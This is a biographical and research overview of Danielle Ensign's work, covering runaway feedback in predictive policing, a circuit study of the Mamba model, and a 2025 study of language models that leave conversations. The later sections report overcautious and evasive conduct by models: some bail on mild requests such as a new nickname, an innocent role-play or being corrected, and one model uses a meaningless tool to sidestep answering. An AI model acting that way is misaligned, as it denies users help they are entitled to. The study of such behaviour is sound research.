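# Danielle Ensign: career and research in interpretability and model welfare

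## Research at the University of Utah and first writing on AI, 2017–2023

Danielle Ensign is a machine learning researcher who works on AI safety. Ensign published three papers from the University of Utah in 2017 and 2018, two of them about algorithms in criminal justice, then published little research for several years. In 2024, after entering AI safety through the mentoring program MATS, Ensign published a study of the inner workings of Mamba, a language model with an unusual design. In a fellowship program run by the AI company Anthropic, Ensign wrote a 2025 study of when language models choose to leave a conversation.

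Ensign's later work is in two young fields, mechanistic interpretability and model welfare. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying the computations its parts perform. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the network as a graph of connected components and look for a circuit, a small part of that graph that suffices for one behaviour. Model welfare is the study of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally and how people should respond if they do. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) start from uncertainty about whether AI systems have such interests and do not claim that present models do. Much of the discussion in both fields takes place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, where Ensign has posted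 since at least 2020.

The Utah papers list the university as Ensign's affiliation, and one specifies its School of Computing. The public record contains no degree, subject or graduation date, and the affiliation alone does not show whether Ensign was a student or an employee.

Good evidence suggests that the Utah author and the later safety researcher are the same person. ML Anthology, an online bibliography, lists two of the Utah papers and the Mamba paper under a single author, though bibliographies sometimes merge people who share a name. Stronger evidence comes from Scott Neville, who co-wrote all three Utah papers and is thanked in both the 2024 and the 2025 paper. The forum writing also appears to be by the same person, since replies from Ensign's LessWrong account answer readers' questions about the 2025 study and link to its data.

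### Runaway feedback in predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to recommend where police should patrol. Crimes that officers discover on those patrols are added to the records, which the software then uses to plan the next patrols. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed by simulation that PredPol, a commercial system of this kind, could keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods even where the underlying crime rate called for a different deployment. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) wanted to prove why this happens. Ensign wrote the paper with Neville and Suresh Venkatasubramanian at Utah, Sorelle Friedler of Haverford College and Carlos Scheidegger of the University of Arizona, and they presented it in February 2018 at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency.

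Their model is an urn of coloured balls, in which each colour stands for a district and each ball for one recorded crime. Every day someone draws a ball at random, and the city's single officer patrols the district of that colour. The ball is then returned, along with one new ball of the same colour for each crime the officer found. A district with more recorded crime is therefore more likely to be patrolled, and only the patrolled district can add to the record that day. The officer has no prejudice and finds crime at the true local rate, so any distortion comes from how the data are collected.

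Suppose an officer finds an average of 3 crimes a day in district A and 2 in district B. The urn starts with 30 balls for A and 20 for B, which matches A's true 60% share of crime. On the first day, the officer goes to A with probability 0.6, which adds 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 balls for A on average, and to B with probability 0.4, which adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 balls for B. About 69% of the new data therefore comes from A, although A has only 60% of the crime. A's higher crime rate is counted twice because it increases both the number of crimes found per visit and the number of visits.

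The next day's patrols follow the shifted record. If *p* is A's share of the balls, and the daily rates are λ_A and λ_B, then the share moves on average in proportion to

*p*(1 − *p*)(λ_A − λ_B).

When A's rate is higher, this is positive for every share between 0 and 1, so no mixed allocation is stable. That agrees with the theorem for unequal crime rates, under which A's share of the urn tends to 100% with probability one. The last factor is also why the size of the problem depends on the disparity between the districts. Ensign and colleagues establish this dependence quantitatively.

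The drift can be slow. If the urn in the example follows its average path, A holds 75% of the balls after 100 days but only about 94% after thirty years. If both districts have the same crime rate, there is no average drift, but nothing corrects an early imbalance either. The urn settles at a share that depends on chance in the early draws, so two districts with the same crime rate can end up with very unequal patrols.

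Real police departments also receive reports from residents, regardless of where officers are. These reports weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. If residents in the example report 1.5 crimes a day in A and 1 in B, in addition to those the officer discovers, A's share of the balls in the urn no longer approaches 100%. It settles where A's share of the new balls equals its share of the old ones. That is about 69%, still well above A's true share of crime, 60%.

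Ensign and colleagues' remedy filters the data that goes into the prediction software without changing the software itself. The more likely the system was to send an officer to a district, the less likely a crime discovered there is to enter the record. In the urn model, the filter draws a second ball after the patrol and adds the new balls only if its colour differs from the first. When A holds 75% of the urn, the filter keeps a quarter of the discoveries in A and three quarters of those in B. The average additions are 0.75 × 0.25 × 3 = 0.56 for A and 0.25 × 0.75 × 2 = 0.38 for B, a ratio of 3 to 2. The ratio is the same for any other mix of the two colours, so A's share of the record returns to 60%. This matched the group's simulations, in which the unfiltered model fell into a runaway feedback loop and the model with filtered inputs learned the true crime rate.

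According to a University at Buffalo lecture on the model, it makes "A LOT of simplifications", such as having one officer who can visit one region a day. The model also assumes that patrols do not deter crime and that officers look equally hard in every district. If officers did look harder in some districts, filtering would not correct for it, because it adjusts for how often police visit a place, not for what they choose to record there. The proof does show that honest officers and a sensible-looking rule are enough to produce a badly distorted record, which critics of such software could otherwise only suspect.

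### Two papers in learning theory

Whether the runaway urn is a bad policy depends on the goal. If a city has one officer and wants to catch as many crimes as possible, it should send that officer to A every day, which is roughly what the urn ends up doing. This policy fails only if the city also wants to know its crime rates or share out its patrols. In *Decision making with limited feedback* (2018), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues asked how well any algorithm could catch crime when it sees only part of the results. They used partial monitoring, a framework in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and receives some signal other than the loss, which stays hidden. Here an action is a way to distribute *k* officers over *d* districts, each officer can catch one crime, and the loss is the number of crimes nobody caught.

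Police cannot count the crimes they missed, so the proof uses the number of idle officers, those who caught nothing, instead. In the group's example, four officers cover three districts with 2, 1 and 4 crimes. Sending 1, 3 and 0 officers leaves five crimes uncaught and two officers idle. The difference, three, is total crime minus total officers, so it would be the same under any other deployment of the four officers. An algorithm that does well at reducing idle officers therefore does equally well at reducing missed crime. This gives a bound on regret, the extra loss compared with the best fixed deployment in hindsight, of order *kd*√(*kT*) over *T* rounds, so average regret per round approaches zero as *T* grows. If residents report every crime, the bound improves to order *kd*√(*T* log *k*).

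The same paper also considers parole, where a board that keeps someone in prison never learns whether that person would have reoffended, just as a grower who sells an apple untasted never learns whether it was bad. Learning theorists had already solved this "apple tasting" problem, and Ensign and colleagues showed that parole has the same mathematical form. Because only release shows whether someone reoffends, the resulting algorithm randomly releases some people its classifier would have held, and does so less often as the classifier improves. They concede that random release may not be tenable in practice. Courts approximate it when they assign cases to judges at random, since some judges are more lenient than others, but the approximation fails for crimes such as murder, where most judges may lean towards refusal.

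The remaining Utah paper is the closest to Ensign's later subject. A network that recognises cats should give the same answer when the picture is shifted slightly to the left. Mathematicians describe such harmless changes with groups, which are sets of transformations that can be combined and undone. Knowing which transformations a network ignores would partly explain it. In *The Complexity of Explaining Neural Networks Through (group) Invariants*, Ensign, Neville and colleagues (2017) proved that many questions about these invariances are NP-hard, even when an approximate answer would do. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The result holds for any network design that is universal, meaning it can represent essentially any function.

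Their central idea is that anyone who can find a problem's symmetries can also solve it. One simple case that supports this is a network that checks whether a set of true-or-false choices satisfies a logical formula. If no choices satisfy the formula, the network always outputs "no", so rearranging the inputs never changes its output. If some choices satisfy it and others do not, at least one rearrangement changes the output. A fast test for invariance would therefore help decide whether the formula has a solution, a standard hard problem.

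Hardness of this kind concerns the worst case, so it rules out an efficient method that works on every network, unless all those puzzles turn out to be easy. Trained networks may still be easier, or a narrower question may have an answer. Seven years later, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso pursued a narrower question. They call it intractable to find circuits that capture a large language model's behaviour on all inputs, so they study one task at a time.

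### Posts and comments on AI, 2020–2023

In 2020 Ensign posted a list on LessWrong of seven biases that lead people to discount progress in AI. Ensign first argues that a system learns the easiest rule that works, so if the word "death" is enough to sort the training sentences correctly, a very capable system may learn only that. Its failure on a harder test sentence then reveals little about its intelligence, because nothing in its training showed that the simple rule was wrong. Ensign next argues that a rule that seems natural to a human may be hard for a machine to find, while a more complicated one may be easier.

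Ensign gave most weight to the third item. People expect a machine to find easy what they find easy, and they dismiss it when it fails at those things. Ensign thought a model could surpass every living mathematician at proving theorems and still lose track of a character's name after a few paragraphs. Ensign concluded in the post that a superintelligent system will probably still be foolish about something long after it has become dangerous.

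The fourth item is that a poor answer may reflect a poor prompt, because a model trained on human writing must also imitate human mistakes. A failed attempt therefore cannot prove that an ability is absent. This is reasonable, but it makes claims of inability very hard to test, since someone defending the model can always propose another prompt. Ensign then distinguishes knowledge from intelligence with the example of a brilliant alien who would not know whether a horse is larger than a toaster. The list ends with exponential growth and publicity. Exponential growth makes every moment seem too early to act until it is too late. Ensign adds that most such curves probably level off, though possibly far beyond the point of danger. Publicity favours big organisations over small laboratories and independent researchers.

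In a postscript, Ensign responds to the claim that models only memorise and match patterns without truly understanding. In Ensign's experience, people who say this usually mean that the model found a shortcut, solved the problem in an unfamiliar way, or made a mistake no human would make. Ensign shows that such evidence does not establish the claim, but does not say what understanding would be, and so cannot show that the models of 2020 had any.

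Ensign made a more testable prediction in 2021, when answering a question about what the unreleased GPT-4 would be unable to do. Ensign named factoring numbers, solving NP-complete or harder problems, and executing code, and expected GPT-4 to succeed at each on some inputs and fail on others. This was right about the model OpenAI released in March 2023, which made errors on long calculations and could not reliably trace a long program without running it. The forecast was also cautious, because a model that does a limited amount of computation before answering will fail on large enough instances of such problems. Within months of the release, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a tool that runs code, which made the third limit matter much less in practice.

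After GPT-4 came out, Ensign posted a sample of its writing on the forum: four made-up customer reviews of a café. All four used the same name for the café, and three mentioned its resident bees. This was a modest example of the consistency over details that the 2020 post had described as hard for machines.

Beyond these posts, little is documented about Ensign from 2018 to 2023. *The complexity of explaining neural networks through (group) invariants* (Ensign, Neville and colleagues, 2020), published in *Theoretical Computer Science*, is a journal version of their 2017 paper. There is no public record of an employer or further study during this period, or of a new research paper by Ensign between the spring of 2018 and 2024.

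## Joining the MATS program and finding a circuit in Mamba, 2024

Ensign entered AI safety through MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a program of 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research under a mentor. MATS's *Winter 2024* page lists the Mamba paper under that season's cohort, which had 63 fellows and 20 mentors. That cohort was the program's fifth, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. Ensign's mentor was Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, who had co-written the 2023 paper on ACDC, a method for finding circuits automatically. Ensign's reasons for moving into the field are not on the public record.

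MATS fellows can apply for an extension to continue their projects after the main program. That spring, 50 applied and MATS accepted 36, according to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. Ensign's extension came with a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that backed many independent safety researchers. The grant was awarded in April 2024 for six months of circuit-based interpretability work on Mamba, according to Zhang in *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*. In the same report, the fund announced a somewhat higher bar for interpretability grants because the field had become easier to fund from elsewhere. The fund has since closed, and EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* names the Transformative AI Fund as its replacement.

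### How Mamba works

Most language models are transformers. A transformer stores information about every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) and retrieves it through a mechanism called attention, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, replaces attention with a fixed-size state that it updates at each token, so its memory use stays constant. By early 2024, Mamba models had up to 2.8 billion parameters, and their performance improved with size about as well as that of comparable transformers.

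In April 2024 Ensign posted an introduction to the design on LessWrong, written with the interpretability researcher Gonçalo Paulo. Its title, *Ophiology*, means the study of snakes. Ensign and Paulo (2024), in *Ophiology*, start from two equations of a kind that engineers use in control theory:

*h*ₜ = *A* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *B* *x*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C* *h*ₜ + *D* *x*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the input at token *t*, *h*ₜ is the state and *y*ₜ is the output. *A* determines how much of the old state is kept, *B* how strongly the new input affects the new state, and *C* how that state contributes to the output. *D* adds some of the input directly to the output.

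Earlier models of this type used the same *A*, *B* and *C* for every token, so a name and a comma had the same effect on what the state retained. Mamba computes them from the current input. Much of the control comes from the step size Δ. A large Δ erases more of the old state and writes more of the new input, while a small Δ leaves the state almost as it was.

Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0. At each token, the layer multiplies the state by e^(−Δ) and adds Δ times the token's input. The tokens "Lucas", "and" and "Lauren" have inputs 2, 1 and 4. The layer sets Δ to 1 for the names and 0.1 for "and".

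- After "Lucas", the state is 0.368 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2.
- After "and", it is 0.905 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.91.
- After "Lauren", it is 0.368 × 1.91 + 1 × 4 = 4.70.

The word "and" barely changes Lucas's contribution to the state. With a Δ of 1, it would have cut that contribution from 2 to 0.74. If *C* is 0.5 at the last token and *D* is 0, the output is 2.35. A single-number state also mixes the two names together, but real layers have much larger states. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, each layer has 5,120 channels, and each channel has its own state of 16 numbers.

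Before the state update, every channel goes through a short convolution, a weighted sum of the current value and the three before it. In a simpler example from the post, weights of −1, 2 and 3 on the values 4, 5 and 6 give −4 + 10 + 18 = 24. If the only nonzero weight is a 1 on the previous token, the convolution shifts every value one position later. A Mamba layer can therefore carry information between tokens through the convolution over a few positions and through the state over long distances.

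The project also produced MambaLens, open-source software for reading or replacing the values at chosen points inside a Mamba model. Ensign's experiments depended on it.

### A test with three names

In their July 2024 paper, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso asked whether interpretability methods would work on architectures newer than the methods themselves. If they don't, a new architecture could make much of the field's work obsolete. Other groups had already edited facts inside Mamba and steered its output, but nobody had focused on finding circuits in it.

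The test task was indirect object identification (IOI), which researchers had earlier used to find a circuit in the transformer GPT-2 Small. In one example, the model is given "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office ..." and should continue with "Lucas", the only name not repeated. Ensign chose mamba-370m, a model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, because it was the smallest Mamba that did the task well, with about 96% accuracy. Sentences with only two names were too easy and gave misleading results.

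Most of the experiments use resample ablation, which replaces one internal value with the value from a slightly different sentence. For the example it could work like this:

1. Change "Lucas" to "Martha", so that the right answer becomes "Martha". Run the model on this altered sentence and store its internal values.
2. Run the model on the original sentence, but at one chosen place, such as the input to one layer at one token, put in the stored value.
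3. Measure how far the output has moved from "Lucas" towards "Martha".

If the output changes a lot, that place carries information that determines the answer. Setting the value to zero is simpler, but it can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, which makes the resulting errors hard to interpret.

The paper measures the movement by comparing the model's raw scores for the two names. Suppose "Lucas" leads by 4 points in the original run and trails by 4 in the altered run. If the two names tie after the replacement, the result is (0 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.5. A result of 1 means the replacement didn't change the gap between the names, and 0 means the gap became the same as in the altered run.

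### The bottleneck at layer 39

When Ensign replaced the input to each layer at each token in turn, layers 0 and 39 (counting from 0) had the largest effect. Zeroing each layer's output also had the largest effect at these two layers. Ensign could remove about half of the layers with little loss of accuracy by repeatedly choosing the least harmful one.

A further experiment separated the roles of layers 0 and 39. A layer can process each token in place or move information between tokens, which the paper calls cross-talk. Ensign fed values from the altered sentence into every layer's convolution, which also corrupted the state downstream. Ensign then restored the layers one at a time, always picking the one that most improved accuracy, until the model reached about 90%. Ensign always restored layer 39 first. Layer 0 was absent from 82% of the resulting sets of restored layers, so it mostly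 processes each token in place. Layer 15 was in every set, but the paper does not explain its role.

This procedure picks the best layer at each step, which doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set. It also leaves intact any cross-talk that both sentences share, so it detects only the transfers that distinguish "Lucas" from "Martha".

The paper's most specific finding is that layer 39's convolution moves each name forward one token before it enters the layer's state. Plots of the state had shown strong traces one token after each name, but an earlier layer could have moved the names. To check, Ensign replaced the convolution's inputs separately for each relative position and found that the input from the previous token was the one that mattered. In the example, "Lucas" enters the state at the word "and", and the first "Lauren" enters at "went". Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not know why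 the model does this.

They then tried to control the answer. For each name in each position, they averaged the values that enter layer 39's state update over 50 to 100 examples. When they subtracted the average for "Lucas" and added the average for "Martha", the model scored the new name above the old one more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the layer represents names linearly, as directions that can be added and subtracted.

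The averages for the three names in the first sentence were interchangeable, so one from the first position worked in the third. The averages for the two repeated names were much less compatible with those three. By layer 39, then, the model already represents a repeated name differently from a new one, a distinction required to identify the name that is not repeated.

The layer's convolution cannot mark the repetition. In this model its weight on the token three places back is always zero, which Ensign and Garriga-Alonso attribute to a probable bug in Mamba's training code. From "gave", the convolution reaches only "gave", "Isaac" and "and". From "went" in the first sentence, it reaches only "went", "Lauren" and "and". The full stop between the sentences is out of range, so the tokens within range don't show whether a name is a first or second mention. Some earlier layer must have passed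 that information along, but the paper does not establish how.

### Tracing connections with gradients

To get from one important layer to a circuit, Ensign had to find which layers feed which. Every layer in Mamba adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input, so a researcher can replace one layer's contribution to one later layer without changing anything else. The 48 layers, the initial word representations and the final output have 1,225 such connections between them. ACDC tests them one by one, which is slow.

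Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all the connections together. It first records how each layer's output differs between the original and altered sentences. It then computes the gradient, the rate at which the final measurement would change if the input to a later layer changed slightly. For each value in a connection, the method multiplies the difference by the gradient, then adds up the products to estimate the connection's effect. For example, if a replacement would lower one input value by 2, and the measurement rises by 0.3 for each unit of that value, that value contributes −0.6. Because the gradient at one point can mislead, Ensign used a refinement called integrated gradients, which averages over several points between the two sentences. A search through the ranked connections then found the smallest set that kept accuracy at 85% or more.

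Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also modified the method to score each connection separately at each token. The result supported their conclusion from the ablation experiments that layer 39 contributes to the answer only at the final token, the word "to". Cutting all of layer 39's outgoing connections at other tokens lowered the circuit's accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

The connections into layer 39 are much less tidy. With 39 earlier layers and five name positions in the sentence, there are 195 possible connections, and the paper lists 184 of them as part of the circuit. Layer 39 is a real bottleneck, but the diagram does little to explain how the model finds the missing name, because almost every earlier layer feeds into layer 39.

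Ensign later defended gradient estimates in a LessWrong discussion after another user doubted their accuracy. In Ensign's experience, they were "almost identical" to the results of ablating each component, and Ensign pointed to plots in the Mamba paper that compare the two. The other user replied that gradients fail when a softmax saturates. A softmax turns a set of scores into shares that add up to 1. When one score is much higher than the others, small changes barely affect its share, so the gradient is close to zero even if removing the component would change the output completely. Ensign asked for evidence that this matters in current language models and suggested that interpreting the estimates was the harder problem.

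The objection is a good one, and the Mamba plots don't address it, because it concerns the softmax in attention, which Mamba doesn't have. Ensign reported similar agreement in transformers. However, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, found that both ablation and gradients can underestimate the importance of attention components, because the softmax redistributes weight when one score drops. The two methods can therefore agree while both are wrong. Researchers still use the approach. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, built a circuit-tracing method on gradients.

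High average accuracy is also weak evidence that a circuit explains the model. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, another paper MATS lists from Ensign's cohort, Niels uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which published circuits did worst. The known IOI circuit failed to match its full model even on some ordinary sentences from the task. Nobody appears to have run the same test on the Mamba circuit.

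Ensign and Garriga-Alonso call their results initial evidence that circuit methods work well on Mamba. That is a fair claim about the methods, since several of them ran on the new architecture and pointed to the same layer, 39. Their explanation of the model is partial. It covers one task in one small model, using only single-token names, and leaves out the cross-talk before layer 39 and how later layers turn that layer's output into a name. The paper lists these gaps as future work, but there is no public follow-up by Ensign, who turned to studying model behaviour in 2025.

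### Later work on the convolution

In *Towards Universality* (October 2024), Wang, Ge and colleagues reported the same one-position shift in a smaller model, Mamba-130m. They traced it to the convolution and called it the "Off-by-One motif". Their main task was induction, in which a model continues a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, so the shift also occurs outside sentences about necklaces.

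Work on memory tasks suggests that the shift helps Mamba link adjacent tokens. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sequences such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the model must link each letter to the number after it to predict the correct continuation, 3. Mamba learned to do this only if its convolution covered at least two tokens, and it failed altogether without a convolution. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) reports that, in a similar task, the convolution keeps each number in place and shifts each letter one position later, which puts the letter and its number at the same position.

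This is a good reason to expect Mamba to learn such shifts in general. It doesn't fully explain layer 39, because in the IOI sentence the word after a name contains no information about who receives the necklace. The layer may make the shift there because it is useful in other text, though no experiment has yet shown this.

Arora and colleagues designed a second task in which the linked items need not be neighbours. When they removed the convolution, Mamba still learned this task, using two layers in a way that resembles a transformer.

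Researchers have not settled how closely Mamba's circuits resemble those of transformers. Wang and colleagues matched internal features of Mamba with those of Pythia, a transformer of similar size. The average correlation between best matches was 0.74, almost as high as the 0.76 between two Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.78 for activations but only 0.23 for function. These findings can both be true if the networks represent similar things but use them differently. In that case, Ensign's approach of applying the same tools to a new architecture but working out its circuits afresh is safer than assuming that known circuits will reappear.

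Mamba-3, the newest version of the architecture, drops the short convolution that Ensign's best result is about. *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a 2026 post by the model's designers, explains that they replaced it with constant terms added to *B* and *C* and a new update rule that in effect applies a convolution to the input as it enters the state. Putting the old convolution back made performance slightly worse. Leaving it out did not harm retrieval in realistic tests, although small artificial memory tasks became somewhat harder to learn. The designers think the new parts do the same job, but they did not study the mechanism.

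The layer 39 result therefore cannot hold for Mamba-3 in its original form, because Mamba-3 has no separate convolution to move the names. The new update rule could still produce a similar shift, or the model could split the task between two layers, as Mamba did in Arora and colleagues' second task. Ensign's method could distinguish these possibilities. If replacing the state's input at the word after "Lucas" changed the answer, and replacing it at "Lucas" did not, the names would have moved before they reached the state. If the input at "Lucas" mattered, the next step would be to check whether the update rule or a later layer carries the name forward.

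## The Anthropic fellowship and the study of models that leave conversations, 2025

As a fellow in the Anthropic Fellows Program, Ensign carried out the 2025 study of models that leave conversations. Anthropic announced the program as a pilot in which 10 to 15 people would work full-time on safety research with a mentor for six months, without becoming employees. It planned to start the first cohort in mid-March 2025. No public document identifies Ensign's cohort, but Ensign was already sorting conversations for a model welfare project in mid-May 2025, which is consistent with the first.

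Ensign did all the experiments and code and most of the writing. The mentor was Kyle Fish, who joined Anthropic in September 2024 as its first full-time employee working on AI welfare, according to Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher*. Fish told the outlet that the young field needed more concrete empirical work, and Ensign's project is work of that kind. Henry Sleight, a program manager at Constellation, a non-profit with a research centre in Berkeley, helped manage the project. Sleight was supervising more than 15 projects at the time, according to Sleight's page, *Hi, I'm Henry!*

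### Three ways to leave

Ensign gave models three ways to bail, which means leaving the current conversation by a method that the researchers have provided.

One was a tool, meaning outside software that a model can call by writing a request in a set format. Ensign added a tool with a description that allowed the model to call it if it "would prefer to switch to a new interaction". This takes very little extra computation, but it works only with models trained to use tools. The description also sits in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, so a model that handles long texts badly may lose track of it. A model may also take the tool's presence as a hint that it is supposed to leave.

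Models without tool training could instead leave at any time by writing the string SWITCHCONVERSATION, an option described in the system prompt. This takes about as little compute as the tool, but models have had less training in signalling a choice with an arbitrary word, and the string is hard to remove from the text that the user sees.

Ensign also asked the model directly, inserting a well-being check after each reply and deleting it once the model had answered. The model was to answer with one symbol if it felt good about the conversation, and with another if it had felt "disrespected, upset, uncomfortable" or simply preferred to move on. This method works on almost any model, and where the software reports probabilities, a researcher can see how likely each symbol is. However, it requires an extra run of the model after every reply. Its wording is also more leading than that of the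 other two methods, since it names bad feelings as grounds for leaving.

Some models favour the first or last option, so Ensign asked the question in both orders. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the preferred position reversed between parts of the test set, so a fixed correction would not have been enough.

In all three methods, the model was told, truthfully, that its choice would not affect the current conversation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, still sometimes called the tool 5 to 15 times in a row before answering the user. The newer Qwen3-8B handled the instruction better, and often wrote in its reasoning that the call was only a check.

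Ensign also tested whether the mere presence of a tool mattered by giving Qwen2.5-7B a tool that only produced a random word. The model used it to avoid answering. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that calling the tool was a way to sidestep the request without giving unwanted details. A call to the bail tool could likewise be a way to dodge a request, without reflecting any preference about the conversation as a whole. The test covered one small model, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

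### Continuing real conversations

Ensign took real conversations from WildChat and ShareGPT, two public collections of exchanges between people and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Running the original OpenAI models again on so many conversations would have cost too much. Ensign used three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and one of them was Qwen2.5-7B. The procedure worked like this:

1. Take a conversation up to one of the user's messages, including ChatGPT's earlier replies.
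2. Let the open-weight model write the next reply.
3. Check whether it bails.
4. Put ChatGPT's original reply back and repeat from the user's next message.

Between 0.28% and 32% of conversations had a continuation that ended in a bail, depending on the model and the method. These rates are per conversation, so a longer conversation has more chances to include a bail. If a model had an independent 2% chance of bailing at each turn, about 18% of ten-turn conversations would include a bail.

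Qwen2.5-7B bailed in 8,319 WildChat conversations when Ensign used the inserted question. Ensign sorted them with OpenClio, Ensign's own open-source replication of Anthropic's Clio. Anthropic explains that Clio extracts attributes such as topic and language from each conversation and groups similar conversations, and that its analysts see only the groups. In *Show HN*, Ensign, posting as Phylliida (2025), described OpenClio as a general tool for clustering text and linked to a run on about 400,000 conversations. OpenClio runs on local models. It also leaves individual conversations visible, because Ensign wanted it for public data, where privacy mattered less.

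Ensign used these groups to build a taxonomy of situations in which models bail. Many involve requests for harmful help, such as fraud, malware or harassment. Some models also bailed in much milder situations, such as when a user gave them a new name ("Can I call you bro?") or asked for an innocent role-play, or when a story involved a six-month-old tuna sandwich. Other situations concern the model itself, such as when users offer to rescue it or ask whether it fears being shut down.

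Two of the milder cases show why a bail is hard to interpret. A user's remark about struggling with writer's block could trigger one. In Qwen2.5-7B this was partly because the model confused itself with the user and reported that talking about its own struggles was too intense. It also bailed after users correctly pointed out its mistakes. When Ensign asked why, it answered that leaving would stop the user from relying on wrong information, a reason that concerned the user's interests rather than its own. Ensign, Sleight and Fish acknowledge that such explanations may not reflect what caused the behaviour.

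### Correcting the rates

One reason the raw rates are too high is that many bails were mistakes. If a user has asked for several translations in a row, the model may treat the inserted question as one more text to translate. If a user asks for a summary but forgets to attach the document, the model asks for it and then treats the inserted question as the document. In both cases the output can contain the symbol for leaving even though the model never answered the question. Ensign found that 1,852 of the 8,319 bails (22%) were false in this way.

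They were difficult to remove. Ensign tried asking Qwen2.5-7B to confirm that it wanted to leave, which caught only 3 of the 1,852. Letting the model reason first caught 166, about 9%. The best solution was a separate classifier that looked for requests to rewrite, correct or translate text and for missing information. Ensign considered it good enough for analysis but not for a commercial product.

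The other reason is that the earlier replies in each conversation came from ChatGPT, not the model under test. To measure the effect, Ensign took answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to a set of test prompts, presented them to other models as if those models had written them, and then asked the inserted question. Bail rates were up to four times as high as when the models had written their own answers.

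Ensign could not fully explain this. GPT-4 often answered with a stock refusal, and other models frequently bailed after seeing it. But GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers had a similar effect even though they were more varied. Imitation may play some part, although many models bailed far more often than either GPT model did on its own answers.

Ensign, Sleight and Fish combine the two corrections and estimate real-world rates of 0.06% to 7%. For the highest raw rate, the calculation is

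32% ÷ 4 = 8%, and 8% × (1 − 0.22) ≈ 6.2%.

That is slightly below the published 7%. Dividing by 1.22 instead of multiplying by 0.78 gives 6.6%, which rounds to 7%, and the same calculation turns 0.28% into 0.06%, so the published range was probably calculated this way. Multiplying by 0.78 is correct because 22% of all recorded bails were false.

More importantly, the corrections do not apply equally to every method. The 22% was measured with the inserted question on one model. It does not apply to the tool or the string, which insert no message for the model to translate or mistake for a document. If the lowest raw rate came from one of those, the corrected figure should be 0.28% ÷ 4 = 0.07%. The fourfold increase was also measured only with the inserted question, and on short test prompts instead of real conversations. It was also the largest increase, so dividing every rate by four overcorrects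 for models that the borrowed replies affected less. The corrected range is a reasonable guess at the order of magnitude, but it may be too low for many of the models.

### BailBench

The taxonomy became the basis for BailBench, a synthetic set of prompts for comparing many models, including those available only through an online service. It has 163 categories with ten prompts each, or 1,630 in total. Ensign sampled each prompt ten times with each method, producing 16,300 outputs per model for each method. Every prompt is a single message, so each model is tested on its own reply, which avoids the problem of borrowed transcripts. The false bails that affected the WildChat results also did not occur on BailBench.

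Among models available in 2025, the median bail rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open-weight models. The prompts represent situations in which at least some models had bailed, so the typical model stayed in almost all of the cases most likely to make it leave. Rates varied widely between models and between methods, which often disagreed on the same prompt.

Ensign, Sleight and Fish designed BailBench as a diagnostic tool and included rare cases on purpose, so its rates don't estimate how often models would leave real users. About 90% of the prompts (1,460 of 1,630) are related to harm, and the overall rate mostly reflects those. A model that bailed on 1% of the harm-related prompts and 20% of the rest would have an overall rate of only 3%.

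Many of the harmful requests are also exaggerated. The paper calls them "comically evil" and explains that this keeps models from reading them charitably. A set of single messages cannot include abusive users, repeated demands or a long technical support session that goes badly, so the study has little evidence about some of the situations where an option to leave would seem most useful.

### Leaving and refusing

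Besides leaving a conversation, or bailing, a model can avoid a request by refusing it. In this study, refusal means not doing what the user wants while the conversation stays open. If models bailed only where they would also refuse, bail rates would add little to what developers already measure.

The most direct evidence of a difference comes from the real conversations, where 0% to 13% contained a bail but no refusal, depending on the model and method. Like the other raw rates, this range has the problem of borrowed transcripts, and dividing by four would lower its upper end to about 3%. On BailBench, bails without a refusal made up less than 10% of cases for nearly every model.

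These cases are harder to count with the tool or the string than with the inserted question. Ensign inserts the question after the model has replied to the user, so a researcher can check whether that reply was a refusal and then whether the model left. With the tool or the string, the model can leave instead of replying, so there may be no reply to check. For these two methods, the study approximates the joint rate by multiplying the probability that the model does not refuse by the probability that it bails.

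Multiplying the two rates is correct only if bailing and not refusing are independent. Suppose a model does not refuse a prompt 40% of the time and, when it has the tool, bails 50% of the time. The product is 20%, but the same measurements are consistent with an overlap of 0%, if the model bails only when it would otherwise have refused, or 40%, if it bails every time it would otherwise have complied. Since a harmful request could plausibly prompt both refusal and bailing, the product may well overstate how often models bail without refusing. The results from the inserted question are better evidence.

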